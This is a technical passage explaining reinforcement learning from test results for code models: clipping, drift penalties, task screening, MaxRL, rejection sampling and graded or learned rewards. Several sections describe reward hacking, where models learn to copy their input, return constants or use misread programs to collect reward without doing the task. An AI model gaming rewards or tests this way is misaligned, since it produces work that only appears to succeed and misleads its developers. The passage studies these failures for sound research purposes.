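where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model sampled it. If the program passed, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 0.6. If the program failed, it stops once the probability drops below 0.4. Clipping applies only to tokens that have already moved far enough in the desired direction. If other updates have moved one the wrong way, it still gets the full correction.

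A fixed ratio allows rare tokens only small increases in probability. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token at 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. The team found that its models lost variety early in training, so it raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower one at 0.8. *DeepSeek-R1* went much further in one stage and set ε to 10, because lower values cut off the gradients of too many tokens.

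The other common restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Trainers keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, and subtract β KL(p‖p_ref) from the objective, where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the same divergence that measured the gap between a model and its training data. RLHF uses this penalty because developers want to adjust the model's behaviour without changing it too much, and because a learned preference model is easy to exploit.

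With test rewards, many developers weaken the penalty or drop it. *DeepSeek-R1* used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. *DAPO* removes the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to change a lot from its starting point. Dropping it also frees the memory that the frozen copy would use. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty a model may drift into incoherent text. Tests offer only limited protection against this, because they check the program and not the reasoning around it.

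### Groups that teach nothing

If all 8 programs pass or all 8 fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the rewards, despite the compute used to generate and test the programs. Only the drift penalty, if there is one, still affects the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

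If each program passes with probability q, a group of G programs gives no signal with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. On hard tasks nearly all of this comes from the second term, the chance that every program fails:

| Pass rate | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The model therefore often learns least from the tasks it most needs to learn. It also learns little from tasks it has nearly mastered, because at a 95% pass rate, all 8 programs pass 66% of the time.

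Groups that give no signal are common in practice. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained a model to fix bugs in software projects, with a group of 8 attempts per task. In one run, 44.7% of the groups gave no signal the first time through the data. By the last time through, the share had risen to 51.4%, because the model had learned to solve more of the tasks on all 8 attempts.

One response is to choose tasks by difficulty. Du and colleagues had another model try each of their tasks four times. It never solved 72.7% of them and always solved 13.4%. They kept the tasks it solved one, two or three times, then trained on 951 of these and, separately, on 951 random tasks from the unscreened pool. Training on the selected tasks raised the average score on held-out tasks to 67.1%, while training on the random ones produced no improvement. Screening may also remove broken tasks.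 In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or unsuitable tests.

Another response is to resample. *DAPO* discards every group that gives no signal and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this to the paper's other changes raised accuracy on a mathematics contest from 42% to 50%. The discarded programs still take time to write and check, so *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to predict a task's difficulty before the model attempts it. Resampling also can't help if the model almost never succeeds. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which used sudoku puzzles presented as images, resampling discarded 99.7% of groups on the hardest puzzles because every attempt in them failed. Starting with easier puzzles and working up reduced that to 54.7%.

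Developers can also use larger groups of attempts, as the table suggests. *DRIVE* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model on about 9,000 contest problems with 8 attempts each, then on small sets of the hardest problems with at least 64 attempts each. The model's success rate on new problems from the contest site Codeforces was about 11% after the first stage and 18% after the second. The test had only 33 problems, and the second stage also allowed longer answers, so larger groups may not explain the whole gain.

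All these methods need a model that sometimes succeeds, and SFT is the usual way to get one. Zhu and colleagues began with SFT on 470,000 prompts, using answers from a stronger model. But SFT can make a model's attempts too similar. They found that their model kept returning to the same kinds of solution afterwards, which makes a group of attempts more likely to pass or fail together. Developers can skip SFT if a model is already capable. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, started reinforcement learning directly from Kimi K2.7 Code, an existing coding model. They also gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, so that attempts in a group could earn different rewards even if they all failed.

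### Training an agent on a whole session

Developers increasingly train models as agents, which work on a software project over many turns. At each turn, the model writes a command, such as one to open a file, change a line or run a test. Software executes the command in a sandbox and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. The rollout is now the whole session, and when it ends, the verifier runs the tests on the project as the agent left it and gives a single reward.

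The gradient hardly changes. A group now consists of several sessions on the same task, and every token the model wrote in a session gets that session's advantage. Trainers leave the command outputs out of the calculation. The probability of a whole session includes terms for those outputs, but the sandbox produces them, so the terms don't depend on the model's parameters and drop out of ∇log p.

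In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average session grew from 47 turns and about 43,500 tokens to 83 turns and about 90,900 tokens during training, and all the tokens in a session shared one pass or fail. With so many tokens, the per-token ratios in PPO and GRPO can become unstable, especially in models that send each token through a different part of the network. Du and colleagues therefore used a variant called GSPO, as did Mehta and colleagues. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole session.

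Long sessions also create new ways for a reward to be wrong. If the sandbox crashes, the agent may get a 0 regardless of its work. Du and colleagues removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of sessions for such reasons, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools. In a separate diagnostic run, a failure in setting up the tasks lowered the validation score from 0.556 to 0.150, which made the model seem much worse than it was.

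It's less clear what to do about sessions that reach a length limit. Du and colleagues kept them and used the test result, which teaches the agent to finish in time. Mehta and colleagues excluded them, as *DAPO* had done for long answers in mathematics, to avoid penalising good work that was cut short.

An average session took about 15 minutes, of which the final tests took 36 seconds. Some sessions take far longer, and if training has to wait for the slowest one, hardware sits idle. Du and colleagues let new sessions start while others were still running, so some of the data came from a slightly older version of the model. The ratio ρ corrects for that. After adjusting for differences in hardware, they estimated that a training step took 1.0 hour this way, compared with 1.9 hours when each step waited for the slowest session.

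### Turning pull requests into tasks

A repository task needs a project with a problem to fix and tests that check whether it is fixed. Public software projects contain many of both. Programmers usually propose changes to a project by submitting pull requests, which the maintainers review before merging. Many pull requests fix a problem described in an issue report, and many add tests to show that the fix works.

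*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team converts merged pull requests into training tasks. The team's software splits each pull request into a fix patch, which changes the program, and a test patch, which changes the tests. It then restores the project to its state before the fix and packages it with everything needed to run it. The agent gets the project and a description of the problem. The verifier applies the tests after the agent has finished.

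Suppose an issue report describes a program that leaves out the last row when it exports a table. The fix patch corrects the loop that writes the rows. The test patch adds a test that exports a table of three rows and checks that the output has three rows.

Before using the task, the software checks the verifier twice:

- With only the test patch applied, the verifier must fail. If it passed, an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing.
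- With both patches applied, it must pass. If it failed, even the real fix would earn no reward.

If a verifier doesn't meet both conditions, an AI agent tries to repair it.

Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it are called fail-to-pass tests. Most tasks also include pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. In the example, these might check that the program can still import a table. Mehta and colleagues used both kinds, although experts wrote their tasks instead of taking them from pull requests. In their repository tasks, a session that met every new requirement but broke one existing test got a reward of 0.

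Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidate tasks. Basic rules on validity, variety and complexity left 22,806, checking that the tasks could run and be graded left 21,681, and difficulty screening left 2,699. Even so, the before-and-after check shows only that the tests distinguish the original fix from no fix, not that they would accept a different correct fix or that they match the description the agent sees.

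### Giving credit to earlier attempts

A failed attempt may give an agent useful information. For example, the agent might write the averaging function with `//`, see which test failed, and correct the operator. Standard GRPO can reward the successful session as a whole, but it can't identify which failed attempts helped.

*MURPHY* (2025) trains a model on tasks where it writes a program, gets test feedback and tries again. The model first writes 8 programs. For each one that fails, it gets the original task, the failed program and the feedback, and writes 8 revisions. This gives a tree of up to 72 programs. Rewards then pass back from the revisions to the attempts they came from.

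The paper compares two rules for adjusting an attempt's reward based on its revisions. The best-result rule gives the attempt the highest reward that it or any of its revisions earned. The averaging rule averages the attempt's own reward with the mean reward of its revisions, optionally giving the revisions less weight. Suppose an attempt fails with a reward of 0 and 4 of its 8 revisions pass with a reward of 1. The best-result rule raises the attempt's reward to 1, while the averaging rule raises it to (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. GRPO then compares these adjusted rewards among programs written from the same prompt.

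The best-result rule did better than the averaging rule in the tests. With three attempts per task, the OLMo-2 model solved 52.2% of HumanEval tasks after training with the best-result rule and 41.9% after training with the averaging rule. For a small Qwen model, the difference was only one percentage point. The paper's explanation is that averaging weakens the training signal when few revisions succeed.

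A drawback of the best-result rule is that an attempt that fails and then leads to one successful revision gets as much credit as a program that was right the first time. If every failed attempt had a successful revision, all 8 first attempts would get a reward of 1, and the model would learn nothing from the group. In practice, the effect on first attempts seems to have been small. When models had only one attempt, *MURPHY* did about as well as the best alternative, trailing it by at most 1.3 percentage points in the reported results. With three attempts, it was ahead by up to 6.2 points.

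The method is slow, so the developers tried updating the model on only 40 of the 72 programs, choosing the groups of revisions whose rewards varied most. This cut the time spent on updates by 74%, but the whole training step became only 21% faster, because the model still had to write all 72 programs and the sandbox still had to run them.

Branching would take too much compute for a repository agent that takes 80 turns, since the number of branches multiplies at each turn. *CodeLift* (2026) follows a single session instead. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the software saves a copy of the agent's changes so far. The verifier later runs the task's tests on the original project, these copies, and the finished work. Comparing the results shows which parts of the session made more tests pass, so the trainer can assign credit to those parts without branching.

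## Is training on test results another kind of likelihood training?

Training on test results is partly a kind of likelihood training. When a sampled program passes its tests, a reward step moves the parameters in the same direction as a likelihood step on that program. Trainers can also treat the pass rate as a likelihood and maximise its logarithm, which changes how much each task counts. Or they can have the model write programs, keep the ones that pass, and apply ordinary likelihood training to them. Full reinforcement learning has beaten this last method in controlled comparisons, probably because it keeps sampling from the updated model and learns from failures.

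### The likelihood of success

Likelihood training raises the log probability of one reference program. The pass rate P is the sum of p(y | x) over every program y that passes, and log P is the log-likelihood of success.

Program aliasing doesn't distort this quantity, because every passing program counts towards it. In the earlier example with 100 equivalent programs, the reference had a higher log-likelihood under model B (−2.30) than under model A (−4.71). Model A's log-probability of success is −0.11, while model B's is still −2.30 because the reference is the only correct program it writes.

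If the reference program passes its own tests, P is at least the probability the model gives that program. Likelihood training therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate, but as model A shows, the bound can be far below the actual rate. The two are equal only when the model gives no probability to any other passing program.

The likelihood of success also doesn't depend on how the model spreads its probability over the passing programs. A model that always writes the averaging function as a loop scores the same as one that alternates between ten correct versions.

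### Marginal likelihood in semantic parsing

Researchers used this objective before large code models existed, in semantic parsing, the task of turning ordinary language into executable programs. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on simple instructions, such as one to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of a woman dressed in blue. Each training example gave the state of a toy world before and after the instructions were carried out, but no program. They treated the program as a hidden variable and maximised the log of the total probability of all programs that produce the right final state. This is maximum marginal likelihood, where "marginal" means summed over the hidden variable.

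For a single example, the marginal likelihood equals the expected reward. With several examples they differ, because reward training maximises the sum of the pass rates, while marginal likelihood training maximises their product. Suppose one model has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tasks, and another has 0.5 on both. The sums are equal, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so only the marginal likelihood is higher for the second model.

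Guu and colleagues compared the marginal-likelihood and expected-reward weightings using the same method of searching for programs. After five instructions, the models trained with marginal likelihood reached the right state in 48.3%, 34.3% and 33.5% of cases in three toy worlds, while those trained with expected reward did so in 0.0%, 0.6% and 0.0%. This comparison makes reward training look worse than it was, because REINFORCE with its own tuned exploration got 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9%, about as good as standard marginal likelihood. The networks started from random parameters, so passing programs were extremely rare at first, which is when the weighting matters most.

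The experiment also showed that both objectives can reward programs that misread the instructions but reach the right final state. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example reached that state, and almost all of them misread the instructions. For example, if the instruction was to move the man in the yellow hat, a program might move the person in the red shirt, who happened to be the same man. On one training example, a model trained with marginal likelihood put 88.7% of its probability on a program of this kind, so its likelihood of success was high even though it had learned the wrong meaning.

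Both objectives tend to entrench wrong programs that pass the tests, because they weight each passing program by its current probability. If a wrong program is 100 times more probable than the right one, it gets about 99% of the weight. When Guu and colleagues weighted all passing programs equally, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 42.4% in one world but fell from 34.3% to 23.5% in another.

### MaxRL

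*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revives the idea for language models, under the name MaxRL. Its argument starts from a standard series for the logarithm:

log P = −Σₖ (1 − P)ᵏ / k, with k running from 1 to infinity.

Here (1 − P)ᵏ is the probability that k sampled programs all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients gives

∇log P = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reward training maximises the pass rate, or pass@1, so it keeps only the first term. The paper therefore calls it a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood. The approximation is good when the model nearly always passes, because the later terms are then tiny, but at a pass rate of 1% the full gradient is 100 times as large as its first term.

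Switching from REINFORCE to MaxRL requires a small change to the training software. Suppose the model writes N programs for a task and K of them pass. REINFORCE without a baseline adds up ∇log p for the passing programs and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and skips the task if none pass. If one program in eight passes, REINFORCE gives it a weight of 1/8 and MaxRL gives it a weight of 1.

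On average, dividing by K gives exactly the first N terms of the series. The proof is short:

1. If at least one program passes, the average of ∇log p over the passing programs is an unbiased estimate of ∇log P, which equals ∇P / P.
2. At least one program passes with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, so the average update is ∇P × (1 − (1 − P)ᴺ) / P.
3. That fraction equals 1 + (1 − P) + … + (1 − P)ᴺ⁻¹, and multiplying each term by ∇P gives the matching term of the series, because ∇pass@k = k(1 − P)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇P.

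Larger groups therefore bring the objective closer to log P. In REINFORCE, they only reduce the noise.

The practical version also subtracts a baseline. A program's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one program in eight passes, its advantage is +7 and each failing program's is −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO.

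### How much each task counts

For all these objectives, a task's contribution to the gradient is ∇P multiplied by a weight that depends only on the pass rate.

| Pass rate P | Expected reward: 1 | GRPO: 1/√(P(1 − P)) | Log-likelihood of success: 1/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives extra weight to hard tasks, though less than the log-likelihood does. It also gives more weight to a task the model passes 90% of the time than to one it passes half the time, which is hard to justify.

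The table assumes that the trainer knows the exact pass rate. If the trainer instead samples eight programs at a time, most groups for a task with a 1% pass rate contain no passing program, and the average weight is only about 6.8 for the practical version of MaxRL and 2.6 for GRPO.

Davis and Recht (2025) had already worked out most of this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. They show that GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of √P, and they see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to P itself. With a single task, maximising any increasing function of P is equivalent to maximising P. With many tasks, a flexible enough model maximises all of these functions by always passing. They also object to the name "maximum likelihood" for the log P objective, because log P has no natural reading as a maximum likelihood estimator unless each task has exactly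 one correct answer.

The choice of objective can still matter during training. Suppose one update would raise the pass rate on a hard task from 1% to 2%, and another would raise it on an easier task from 50% to 60%. The first update would increase expected reward by 0.01 and log-likelihood by 0.69, while the second would increase them by 0.10 and 0.18. Somebody who takes the model's first answer would gain more from the second update. The best reason to choose the first is that the model will then pass the hard task more often in later groups and have more successes to learn from.

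### Does the extra weight help?

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports four sets of experiments:

- **Image classification.** Each image has one correct label, so log P is the ordinary likelihood and trainers can maximise it directly. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched direct likelihood training. REINFORCE barely improved on an untrained network, which is almost always wrong.
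- **Mazes.** A small model trained on a million mazes, many with several valid paths. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO, a method that subtracts a group baseline but doesn't rescale the result, with 128. MaxRL with 16 attempts beat GRPO with 128.
- **School mathematics.** On a fixed set of problems, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook them after about 30 passes, and reached a higher peak.
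- **Harder mathematics.** Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. Given a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed up to 19 times fewer samples to match GRPO's results.

None of these experiments involved training on code, but they help answer Davis and Recht's question. MaxRL often had a higher pass@1 than methods designed to maximise pass@1. On the mazes, it reached a pass@16 of 92.2%, compared with 76.7% for a method that directly maximises pass@16. These methods fell short of the best value of their own objectives, so the logarithm seems to have helped mainly by making training easier.

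The nearest result on writing code comes from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which extends MaxRL to graded rewards. The method treats each possible reward level as a separate pass mark, takes the log of the probability of exceeding it, and averages over all levels. With a pass-or-fail reward, all the pass marks describe the same event, so the method reduces to MaxRL.

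They trained Qwen3-1.7B to make C++ programs run faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speedup for a correct one, so copying the input gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the input. More than 98% of its programs were correct, and the average reward settled just below 1. With the new method, fewer programs were correct, but the average reward reached 2.92. The new method's best of 1,024 attempts on each test problem was on average 7.7 times as fast as the input, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO.

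RLOO is supposed to maximise average reward, but the new method got a higher one, so the copying was again a failure of training and not a consequence of the goal. But this reward measured speed as well as correctness, and with a plain pass-or-fail reward, copying would have earned the maximum.

### Likelihood training on the model's own passing programs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses test results without any reinforcement learning software. The model writes many programs for each task, the verifier runs them, and the trainer discards the failures and applies SFT to the rest. Ni and colleagues did something similar when they added self-sampled solutions to their references. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) describes an older, related method, maximum margin reward, which takes the highest-scoring program that gives the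 right answer and uses it as the reference.

RFT can be exactly equivalent to maximising the likelihood of success, P. The gradient of log P is the average of ∇log p(y | x) over passing programs, weighted by how often the model writes them. If the trainer samples new programs before every update and averages over the passing ones for each task, each update is both an ordinary likelihood step and a MaxRL step without the baseline. Davis and Recht make the same connection.

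The usual version differs from this in two ways. The trainer samples only once, from the starting model, and then makes several passes over the same programs. It also puts all the passing programs into one dataset, where easy tasks dominate because more of their programs pass. If every task gets the same number of attempts, each task's share of the dataset is proportional to its pass rate. This cancels the 1/P weight, so the first step follows the gradient of the expected reward rather than that of its logarithm.

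### What do fresh samples and failures add?

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared RFT with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B-Base on the same tasks with the same verifier. Each task describes a series of operations on a range of integers, such as keeping the multiples of 7, multiplying them by 3 and reporting the median, and the answer is a single integer. Chaudhry searched over 27 training runs to find good settings for RFT, but used an existing recipe for GRPO unchanged. The main comparison used 73 tasks that the starting model sometimes solved.

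| Training | Accuracy on 300 test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| RFT, one round | 66.9% |
| RFT, three rounds with new samples | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than one round of RFT. It drew more samples, 19,200 against 14,016, but that probably doesn't explain the lead, because GRPO still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of 100 tasks where both methods drew 19,200.

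Drawing new samples from the updated model before the second and third rounds recovered 3.2 points, or about 30% of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from learning from failures, from sampling 300 times instead of three, or from a higher learning rate. Chaudhry had predicted that choosing tasks with mixed results, the only ones that update the model under GRPO, would recover most of the gap, but it didn't help RFT at all.

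These results cover one artificial task and one model, with three runs per method. Running the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the 30% is only a rough figure. The RFT baseline was also weak. In the mixed-difficulty set, only 595 of RFT's 7,961 training samples came from hard tasks, where GRPO made most of its gain. Chaudhry points out that two 2025 studies, by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues, found that filtered fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO when it drew new samples at every iteration. A stronger form of RFT might therefore close much of the gap.

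The closest controlled comparison on code trains models to judge programs, not to write them. In Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, a model sees two to five programs for a contest problem and has to pick the only one that passes every test. The researchers compared GRPO with two cheaper methods:

- **RAFT** draws new samples throughout training but learns only from correct answers, using ordinary likelihood training. GRPO beat it by about 12.6 points at each of three model sizes. The smallest RAFT model scored 32.3%, hardly better than guessing.
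- **DPO** learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but the pairs come from a fixed dataset. GRPO led by 23.3 points with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points with 14 billion.

The RAFT result suggests that failures are useful even when the samples are fresh. For the larger models, RAFT's reward stopped rising during training and sometimes fell, while GRPO's kept improving. Fresh samples seem to matter less as models grow, although DPO also uses a different loss, and the smallest DPO model often failed to give a readable answer. Each training step for the largest model cost $37 with GRPO and $13 with RAFT, and GRPO led by only 1.6 points at that size when the wrong programs were nearly correct. It is much easier to pick the right program out of five by chance than to write a working one, so the effect of failures on code generation could be quite different.

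### Whose programs, and what decides that they are good?

The loss function is a minor part of the difference between the two kinds of training, since RFT keeps the likelihood loss and still trains on test results. The main differences are who writes the programs and how the ones worth learning from are chosen. In SFT on reference solutions, the programs usually come from people or a stronger model, and training treats them as correct. With test rewards, the model writes the programs itself, and the test results determine which are worth learning from.

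Trainers can make either change without the other. The AlphaCode team trained on other people's programs but used test results to label them as right or wrong. A trainer could also fine-tune a model on its own programs without checking them, but the model would learn to repeat its mistakes along with its successes.

The source of the programs seems to matter a great deal in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which uses a proof checker instead of a test suite. SFT on correct reference proofs left the model worse than before training, both at writing code and at repairing the annotations that the checker needs. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward did better than SFT on both tasks, with success rates of 71.0% and 75.2%. The paper's explanation is that a finished proof shows what a successful repair looks like but not what to try when the current attempt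 is failing. However, the references were single answers, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts at the task, so the training data differed in format as well as source.

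## Should the reward be pass-or-fail, graded, or judged by a model?

If a task has good tests and the model sometimes passes them, pass-or-fail is the safest reward, because a program that fails any test gets no credit. Graded rewards and learned judges help most when pass-or-fail gives no information, either because every attempt fails or because the user cares about something that tests don't measure, such as the look of a web page. But they reward signs of a good program, and a model can learn to produce those signs without writing a good program.

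### Four grades of failure

Early code models rarely passed all of a task's tests. Even after reinforcement learning, the 770-million-parameter model that Le and colleagues trained for *CodeRL* solved only 2.69% of the problems in APPS, a large collection of programming problems, at the first attempt. With a pass-or-fail reward, nearly all of its programs would have earned the same zero. They used four levels instead:

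| Outcome | Reward | Example for the averaging function |
|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't compile | −1.0 | A bracket is missing |
| It crashes when run | −0.6 | It divides by `len(nums)`, but the list is called `numbers` |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 | It uses `//` |
| It passes every test | +1.0 | It uses `/` |

The penalty for compile errors pushes the model towards valid syntax, and the penalty for crashes pushes it towards programs that run to the end. A program that runs but gives a wrong answer gets the smallest penalty. The biggest step in reward, 1.3, is from a wrong answer to a pass, so a correct program scores well above the rest.

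Graded rewards let a model improve before any of its programs pass. Le and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each sampled program's reward. The baseline was the reward of the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. If that program crashes (−0.6) and a sampled one fails a test (−0.3), the sampled program has an advantage of −0.3 − (−0.6), or +0.3, and training makes it more likely even though it is wrong.

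In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) kept the same four values but considered them too sparse, since most programs still share a grade with many others. Their method, PPOCoder, adds two scores for similarity to the reference solution. One is the share of the reference's syntax tree that reappears in the program, and the other compares how values flow between variables in the two solutions.

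The similarity scores give different rewards to programs that fail in the same way, but they also bring program aliasing back into the reward. Suppose a wrong program scores 0.9 on both similarity measures, and a correct program written differently scores 0.2 on both. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the wrong program gets −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.5, while the correct one gets 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

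RLTF, another method from 2023, added the share of tests passed to the reward. Under the four grades alone, a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets −0.3, the same as one that passes none. RLTF scores the first program higher, without using the reference solution.

### When partial credit points the wrong way

Suppose a function should count the duplicate entries in a list, and 8 of its 10 tests use lists without duplicates. A program that always returns 0 passes those 8 tests and fails the other 2. Its reward is 0.8 if we score by the share of tests passed, and 0 if we score pass-or-fail.

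If a real attempt to count duplicates passes all ten tests with probability p and otherwise passes three, it earns p + 0.3(1 − p) on average. This exceeds the useless program's 0.8 only if p is above 71%, so the graded reward favours the useless program until the model is that good. With a pass-or-fail reward, real attempts earn more on average as soon as p is above zero.

A correct program still earns the most under either reward, so only a model that can't yet write one reliably is at risk. Once such a model almost always writes programs that just return 0, it stops sampling the real attempts it could learn from. The models that learned to copy their input instead of speeding it up got stuck in much the same way.

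But a pass-or-fail reward gives no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so on hard tasks the alternative is partial credit, which may mislead. Whether that is better than no signal depends on the tests. The share passed is a fair measure of progress if each test covers a separate feature that takes work to build, but not if most tests have the same easy answer. Developers can also attach conditions to partial credit, as Mehta and colleagues did when they gave no reward to a repository session that broke an existing test.

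In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) also reward steps that come before any test passes. A program scores 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. They chose these steps because about a quarter of the failures in their benchmark produced no output, often because the program computed a value and never printed it.

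Under this scheme, a program that prints "hello" gets a reward of 0.6, while a nearly finished solution that crashes gets 0.2. The reward for printing matters less later in training, because once every attempt prints something, they all get the same 0.6 and a good baseline cancels it.

There is very little evidence that the scheme works. Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and evaluated it on 20 prompts. The share of valid programs rose from 45% after supervised fine-tuning to 60% in the best run, but fell to 15% and 25% in two others. The model from the best run passed at least one test on only one of the 20 prompts, and no other version passed any tests. Sijwali and Saha didn't train a model with a pass-or-fail reward for comparison.

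### Comparing the rewards in training

A 2025 report from Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect, *Technical Report: Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language*, compares three ways to compute the reward from test results. Q is a terse language for analysing financial data, and general-purpose models struggle with it. The team trained Qwen-2.5 14B with GRPO on 542 problems, sampling four programs for each. The first reward was the share of tests a program passed, the second gave 2 points only if it passed them all, and the third combined the two.

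The report's discussion favours "richer reward signals" but doesn't quantify the difference. Still, there is a good argument for the combination. If the bonus is added to the share, a full pass is worth 3. In the duplicates example, real attempts then beat the constant 0 once p exceeds 19%, instead of 71%. Partial passes still provide some signal, but the incentive to settle for them is much weaker.

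A developer can also reward code without running it. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Execution* on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Their static check is the score from Pylint, which reads Python code and flags undefined names, unreachable lines, unused variables and poor style. They compared it with four other rewards on two models, counting a task as solved only if all three sampled programs passed.

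| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity to the reference | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Any code in the answer | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |

The Pylint reward beat the test reward in all four columns and cut the time per rollout from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. Its lead was between 0.4 and 1.8 points in three columns and much larger for DiffuCoder on HumanEval. That larger gain is hard to credit to static analysis, because DiffuCoder also reached 65.2 with the reward in the last row, which checks whether an answer contains code. Almost every answer soon did, so the model could learn very little from that reward. The test-trained model's 53.9 therefore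 looks like the result of a training run that went badly.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the test reward to the difficulty of the training tasks, on which nearly all attempts failed. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they revealed a random quarter of the reference solution's tokens during training, the model trained on the test reward scored 68.1 on HumanEval and 16.3 on LiveCodeBench, better than with the Pylint reward without hints. This was one of the best of nine hint settings, and some of the others did no better than having no hints, but it shows that test rewards can work on these tasks if the model succeeds often enough.

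Pylint also doesn't check whether a program does what the task asks. It would give the averaging function the same score with `//` as with `/`. A static check may help train a model that often uses undefined names or writes broken control flow, but it adds little for one that already writes clean code.

*CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pass-or-fail reward and adds a second exercise. When a program fails, the model gets the program and an input and has to predict the final value of each variable. Its reward is the share it predicts correctly. For the faulty averaging function and the input [1, 2], it would have to work out that `//` produces 1, which is the fact it needed to avoid the bug.

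They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on about 27,000 contest problems, with these exercises making up 40% of each batch. Average accuracy on three code-writing benchmarks was 57.8% before training, 60.9% with ordinary GRPO and 63.7% with the exercises. On a benchmark where models predict a function's output, accuracy was 66.0% with GRPO and 85.0% with the exercises. The exercises also helped Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 30.9% with GRPO alone and 42.1% with the exercises.

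Partial credit is fairly safe here because the model earns it for predicting what a program does, and running the program shows exactly what it does. A program that always returns 0 still earns nothing in the main task. Results were worse when the exercises also included programs that had passed, apparently because those programs were too easy to trace.

### Learned reward models

A learned reward model is a neural network that reads a task and a program and produces a score. It needs no tests while the code model trains, and it can give different scores to programs that would all fail the tests. DeepSeek avoided such models in the reasoning training of *DeepSeek-R1* because of the risk of reward hacking at large scale. Having to retrain the reward model would also take more computing power and complicate the process.

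Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, nevertheless trained a reward model that beat test rewards. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with tests on 24,000 contest problems and kept the programs it wrote along the way. Then they paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed. The reward model learned to score the passing program higher, using the standard formula for learning from comparisons:

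P(program a is better than program b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the score. If the passing program scores 2 points higher, the formula gives it an 88% chance of being the better one. Training raises the probability of the observed ordering, so this is likelihood training again, applied to test results instead of programs.

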